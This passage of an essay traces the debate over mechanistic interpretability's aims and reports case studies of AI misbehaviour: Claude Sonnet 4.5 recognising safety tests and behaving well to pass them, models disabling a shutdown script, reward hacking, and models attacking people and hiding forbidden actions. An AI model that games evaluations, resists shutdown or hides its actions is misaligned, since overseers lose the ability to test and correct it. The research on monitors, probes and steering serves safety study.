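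The same argument came up again two years later, when a commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before developing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. People don't think less of Darwin because his theory did little for crop breeders at first, but he had no deadline. Most of the researchers in this dispute say they study neural networks to make powerful AI safe. If such AI arrives within a few years, a theory that takes fifty years to become useful will come too late for that purpose, however good it is as science.

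Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind conceded more to the engineers in his reply. Speaking only for himself, he described the work as mainly a bet on "new affordances", new things people can do to a model, which they could use to build new alignment techniques or improve existing ones. Unlike Ngo's defence, this one can be proved wrong, because after a few years somebody can check whether any alignment method relies on what interpretability produced.

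Segerie later reviewed his own post and wrote that some of its claims were no longer correct. SAEs and methods of steering models had made him more hopeful about the field's progress, though he still saw big problems with SAEs. He stood by what he had written about priorities.

### A goal for 2027

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He envisioned a test, similar to a brain scan, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix a problem, and scan it again to check whether the training had worked.

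Amodei admitted that nobody could yet do this. Even if researchers knew every feature and circuit in a model, he wrote, they would still have to work out how to use them: "There's still a gap from abstract theory to practical value." As evidence that the gap was closing, he cited the auditing game in which human teams looked for a hidden objective, but SAEs turned out not to be necessary for winning it.

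He still supported the whole of the ambitious programme. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. He also thought there were probably millions of circuits, which the company hoped to find automatically.

His dates do not fit together well. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses might exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to use them without knowing how they worked. The 2027 goal therefore looks more like an estimate of when people would need the tool than of when it would be ready.

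### Google DeepMind stops trying to explain everything

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published something close to the written plan that Segerie had asked for. The team no longer aimed at complete reverse-engineering. It answered the question of whether it was just giving up with "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". It still aimed to make sure that the arrival of AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) goes well, but it decided that this did not require a nearly complete understanding of any model.

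The team listed several obstacles to such an understanding. Networks seem to spread features across several layers as well as many neurons. Modern systems write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so their behaviour no longer comes from a single pass through the network. SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained, and the leftover does not look like mere noise, because larger SAEs find new concepts in it. Networks also compensate for damage, which makes ablation results harder to interpret. Building readable models at the frontier remains far too expensive. The team acknowledges that none of this proves the ambitious aim is impossible. It calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and objects only to treating it as the main one.

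The team instead recommends working backwards from a goal. A researcher first picks a "North Star", a problem whose solution would help with future systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Nobody can experiment on future systems, so the researcher needs a proxy task on a current model, such as suppressing the effect of test awareness in a model that behaves well only because it has noticed the test. The team judges a proxy task by whether success would convince the researcher that the North Star was closer. It warns that people can fool themselves here too. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a badly chosen benchmark but miss models that lie more carefully.

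The evidence must also mean something to people outside the field. Suppose a researcher claims to have found where a model represents the fact that it is being tested. An SAE feature with a suitable description and some effect on the output would not impress the team much. It would be more impressed if adding a vector made from prompts about testing changed how often the model resorts to blackmail.

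The team's other rule is to try the simplest methods first. Researchers should start with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and invent a new method only when these have failed. The team had noticed that it, like other interpretability researchers, was strongly biased towards intellectually satisfying techniques. It would be delighted if reverse-engineering produced a complicated method that verifiably worked on an important task, but it wants to judge reverse-engineering by such results rather than by how closely an SAE reconstructs activations.

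This is close to the standard Casper set in 2023. The team thanks him, among others, for making these points earlier, and thanks Shah for being right about many of them well before the rest of the team. Two cases helped illustrate the new approach.

### A model that recognised the test

Anthropic tests its models for misaligned behaviour before releasing them, and some of these tests give the model an opportunity to blackmail somebody. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time. According to Google DeepMind, this was because it was much better than earlier models at recognising a test, and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass.

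More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they are difficult to write because the model can recognise text written by a language model, and most of the easy ways to produce tests rely on such text. Lindsey's team at Anthropic changed the model's activations instead. Nanda said in his talk that the team took prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", computed the difference between the activations they produced, and subtracted that vector while the model took the tests. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

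The best steering vector needed only one pair of prompts. SAEs did no better, although a year earlier Nanda's team would have expected them to make it easier to steer a model away from such an abstract concept. In the talk, Nanda said, with an expletive, that the field's long effort at near-complete understanding had been basically useless here.

The experiment is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but the 8% is weaker evidence of what the true figure would be. Google DeepMind considers the tests highly contrived, and raises the possibility that the vector contained something besides awareness of being tested. If it also pushed the model towards bad behaviour, the experiment partly created what it seemed to reveal. The team does not believe this happened. But Lindsey's account of the work reports that a number of other vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was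 in a test without making it blackmail anyone. Those vectors may have changed what the model said without changing what it believed, or the successful vector may have done something extra. Researchers cannot decide between these explanations by looking at the rate of misbehaviour, and they would be wrong to choose a vector because it raises that rate.

It is still an impressive answer to the critics. An important safety test had broken, and people who knew how to work with activations largely repaired it. This is the kind of new affordance that Shah had bet on. But research on circuits contributed very little. Lindsey's team made the repair without knowing how Sonnet recognises a test or how that recognition changes its decisions.

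### A model that would not shut down

The second case began with a model that seemed to be protecting itself. The model was solving math problems in a computer terminal, using a command to request each new one. Before it had finished them all, it was told that its next request would cause it to be shut down. The terminal also contained the shutdown script, which the model could disable. Models sometimes did so, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

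Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether the failure of the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to allow a shutdown was a sign of misalignment. The more elaborate methods are expensive to run on that model, so the researchers started by reading what it wrote while it reasoned. Gemini appeared to be confused. It had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, could not do both, and sometimes gave priority to the problems. The researchers then added to the prompt that the shutdown took precedence over everything else. Gemini complied every time, and they ended the investigation.

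Changing the prompt was a proper experiment, since the explanation that the model was confused predicted the result. The result is not quite conclusive, because a model with a weak preference for staying switched on might also obey a sufficiently clear order. Confusion is the better explanation because the model's reasoning, written before anyone changed the prompt, described the conflict between the two instructions.

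The explanation also has a known limit. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Nanda's team could not investigate because OpenAI does not publish these models. The team guessed that a model trained heavily on programming might treat the shutdown script as another puzzle to solve. Somebody with access to the model's activations might be able to test that guess, and for this sort of question interpretability could do better than reading the model's output.

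### Which of these successes count

Google DeepMind sorts research by whether it looks inside the model and whether its purpose is to explain anything. The two cases fall into different boxes:

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the model's internals** | Mechanistic interpretability | Steering Sonnet 4.5 |
| **Uses only inputs and outputs** | The shutdown study | Ordinary machine learning |

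The critics had aimed at work that both uses a model's internals and explains the model, and neither case does both. In the first, researchers used a model's internals without explaining them, and in the second they explained a model's behaviour without using its internals. The team used to think of its field as work that does both, but now includes work that does either.

An engineer has no reason to care how the work is classified, and Google DeepMind calls its name unimportant. It argues that interpretability researchers are unusually good at both kinds of work because they have practice in handling activations and testing explanations of puzzling behaviour. That may be true, but the team itself says this scientific mindset is hardly unique to interpretability, and two successes chosen as illustrations are not enough to establish how much the earlier research on circuits contributed to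 that mindset.

The cases do support the narrower conclusion that other methods don't clearly beat interpretability on every task. Segerie had suspected that people could do better without interpretability whatever they wanted to do, and in the shutdown study they could. But with Sonnet 4.5, the alternative was to write tests that the model would not recognise, and Google DeepMind could not think of any method it expected to work better than steering.

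### The case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose team built the weight-sparse transformers, defended the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same week. He gave two main reasons for wanting to understand networks fully. First, two explanations sometimes predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model is either honest or pretending to be, and people can then tell which is right only by understanding the mechanism. Second, he expected future systems to be very different from current ones, and people who know why a safety measure works have some idea of which changes would break it.

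Both sides want their results to remain useful for future systems, but they disagree about what will still apply. Google DeepMind thinks that most facts about a current model will not be directly useful later, and that experiments on it mainly show which methods work. Gao's second reason is a problem for that view. Nobody knows exactly why subtracting one vector made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more, so researchers cannot predict whether the same method will work on the next model. They have to test it, and the result might be harder to interpret if that model is more capable.

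Nanda's team could reply that understanding that nobody can obtain does not carry over either. Whether people can obtain it is partly an empirical question, and some newer evidence is encouraging. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 article whose choice of circuits Casper had criticised. He now thinks that he and Olah misread one of those circuits, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. That example had helped persuade researchers of superposition. Cammarata attributes many of the unreadable neurons in the old image classifier to faults in its design. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

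Cammarata extends the claim to language models. From a preliminary check of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that about 7% have two related functions. Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, had been unable to interpret the median neuron in their one-layer model. If Cammarata is right, superposition is a much smaller obstacle than Google DeepMind thought.

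Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how much of a neuron's weak activity is included. Knowing what most neurons respond to does not explain how billions of weights combine them to produce an answer. Nor does it address the team's other obstacles, such as self-repair and long chains of reasoning. Still, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

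### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

A different objection to the pragmatic approach is that researchers who chase a score will stop asking why anything happens. Some work on "unlearning" shows what they might miss. Unlearning methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and a natural measure of success is how badly the model then does on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked at the neurons of models trained this way. Most of the methods they tested appear to lower accuracy through something like a hidden switch, while leaving the knowledge in the model.

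A team that judged those unlearning methods only by accuracy would have believed that they worked. In the same study, single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which fits the familiar result that simpler trained methods do better at detection. A researcher who dropped neurons for that reason would have lost a way to see how the unlearning had failed. The finding that the knowledge was still there is itself practical, though, because it matters to anyone relying on unlearning, and researchers could turn it into a proxy task that tests which tools reveal the remaining knowledge.

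Google DeepMind answers the objection in more or less this way, arguing that a proxy task can be a prediction that would come out differently if the explanation were wrong. Its example comes from a project that compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model. The two made nearly the same predictions except at a few points, notably the beginnings of sentences such as "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. If someone supplied the "Wait", the base model could reconsider reasonably well, so the researchers suspected that training had mostly taught the model when to do so. They tested this by having the base model write the answer while the reasoning model only decided when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

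The researchers found a pattern, formed an explanation and only then chose that test to check it. The team is happy with this order as long as the check comes soon. It aims for some sign of success within two weeks. If people cannot find a proxy task after a genuine effort and perhaps one extension, it advises them to move on.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely. By Google DeepMind's account of his views, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for validating a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began without a target, when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. Another project began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two on experiments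 with no definite goal, and eventually found that the direction in which the activations varied most seemed to measure how far the model was in that character. Practical questions came only afterwards, such as whether holding the model to a high value on this direction would make it harder to jailbreak. The researchers might never have found the direction if they had insisted on a practical task from the beginning.

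Google DeepMind admires these results but doubts that most people should copy the method. It argues that Lindsey's group of five was likely to find something interesting wherever it looked, because it had early access to new frontier models and to private training data, and that the group had unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. Both are fair points, and they make the group's record poor evidence about free exploration in general.

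The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many people should do each kind of work. Nanda's team accepts that the greatest discoveries may come from undirected curiosity, though its members differ on how much weight to give this. It still expects too many people to do curiosity-driven work, because researchers enjoy it. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse engineering. Nanda's team finds it hard to tell whether the area is overcrowded. The answer depends on how soon one expects dangerous systems and on whether the work can succeed at all.

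### Anthropic turns to present-day safety work

Anthropic had been the main company pursuing the ambitious aim of a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which had proved difficult. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team had historically concentrated on a long-term programme "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". It now favours research that it expects to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

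The team still does scientific research on how models think. It is willing to describe that thinking "at different levels of abstraction", whereas the older programme broke a network into components and traced how they interact. It also wants to predict how a given kind of training will change a model's behaviour in situations the training did not cover.

Its reasons differ in part from those of Google DeepMind, which had stressed that simple methods are often enough. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the best of those methods, but Lindsey reports that it is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra reveals less than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The shutdown study worked because Gemini wrote down the conflict it was facing. A future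 model might resolve the same conflict without writing it down. Researchers who start with the simplest method would then end up studying the activations, because the simpler methods would have failed.

A commenter on Segerie's post had made this argument in 2023, as a prediction about systems that did not exist at the time. The commenter thought that interpretability might be a hard way to catch deception but that the alternatives were harder, because a deceptive model need not write out its deception in a form people can read.

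The other pressure came from incidents in which Claude and other models had attacked real people and computer systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needed to find out why and explain it publicly. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey regards as a natural question for interpretability. Answering it doesn't require understanding the whole model, because the question is about one event.

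For both purposes the team increasingly relies on tools that translate activations into text, such as the natural language autoencoder. Anthropic used this tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it revealed occasions when the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they corroborated these findings with independent methods. This goes further than the work on Sonnet 4.5, in which Lindsey's team changed a belief they already suspected the model held, because the autoencoder could detect the belief when the model's own words gave no sign of it.

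Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, which directly answers the complaint that nobody used interpretability for anything. But Lindsey says the monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Natural language autoencoders can invent details in their output, which suggests why a company would hesitate to depend on similar tools.

Other companies are working on monitors that need less compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, which is cheating to obtain a high score, as it happens. The probes pick up an internal signal that accompanies the cheating. The title may overstate this result, since a signal can accompany cheating without the model knowing that it is cheating, but the probes could still be very useful. Google DeepMind had also recommended probes for low-compute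 monitoring, so an engineer would want to know how often the tools that need more compute catch something that a probe misses.

Amodei wanted a tool that could detect most problems in a model by 2027, and expected to get there by finding ever more features and circuits. His interpretability team now hopes to detect problems without a complete map of the model. With 2027 a few weeks away, the team would not yet trust its monitors as the main protection against a misaligned model.
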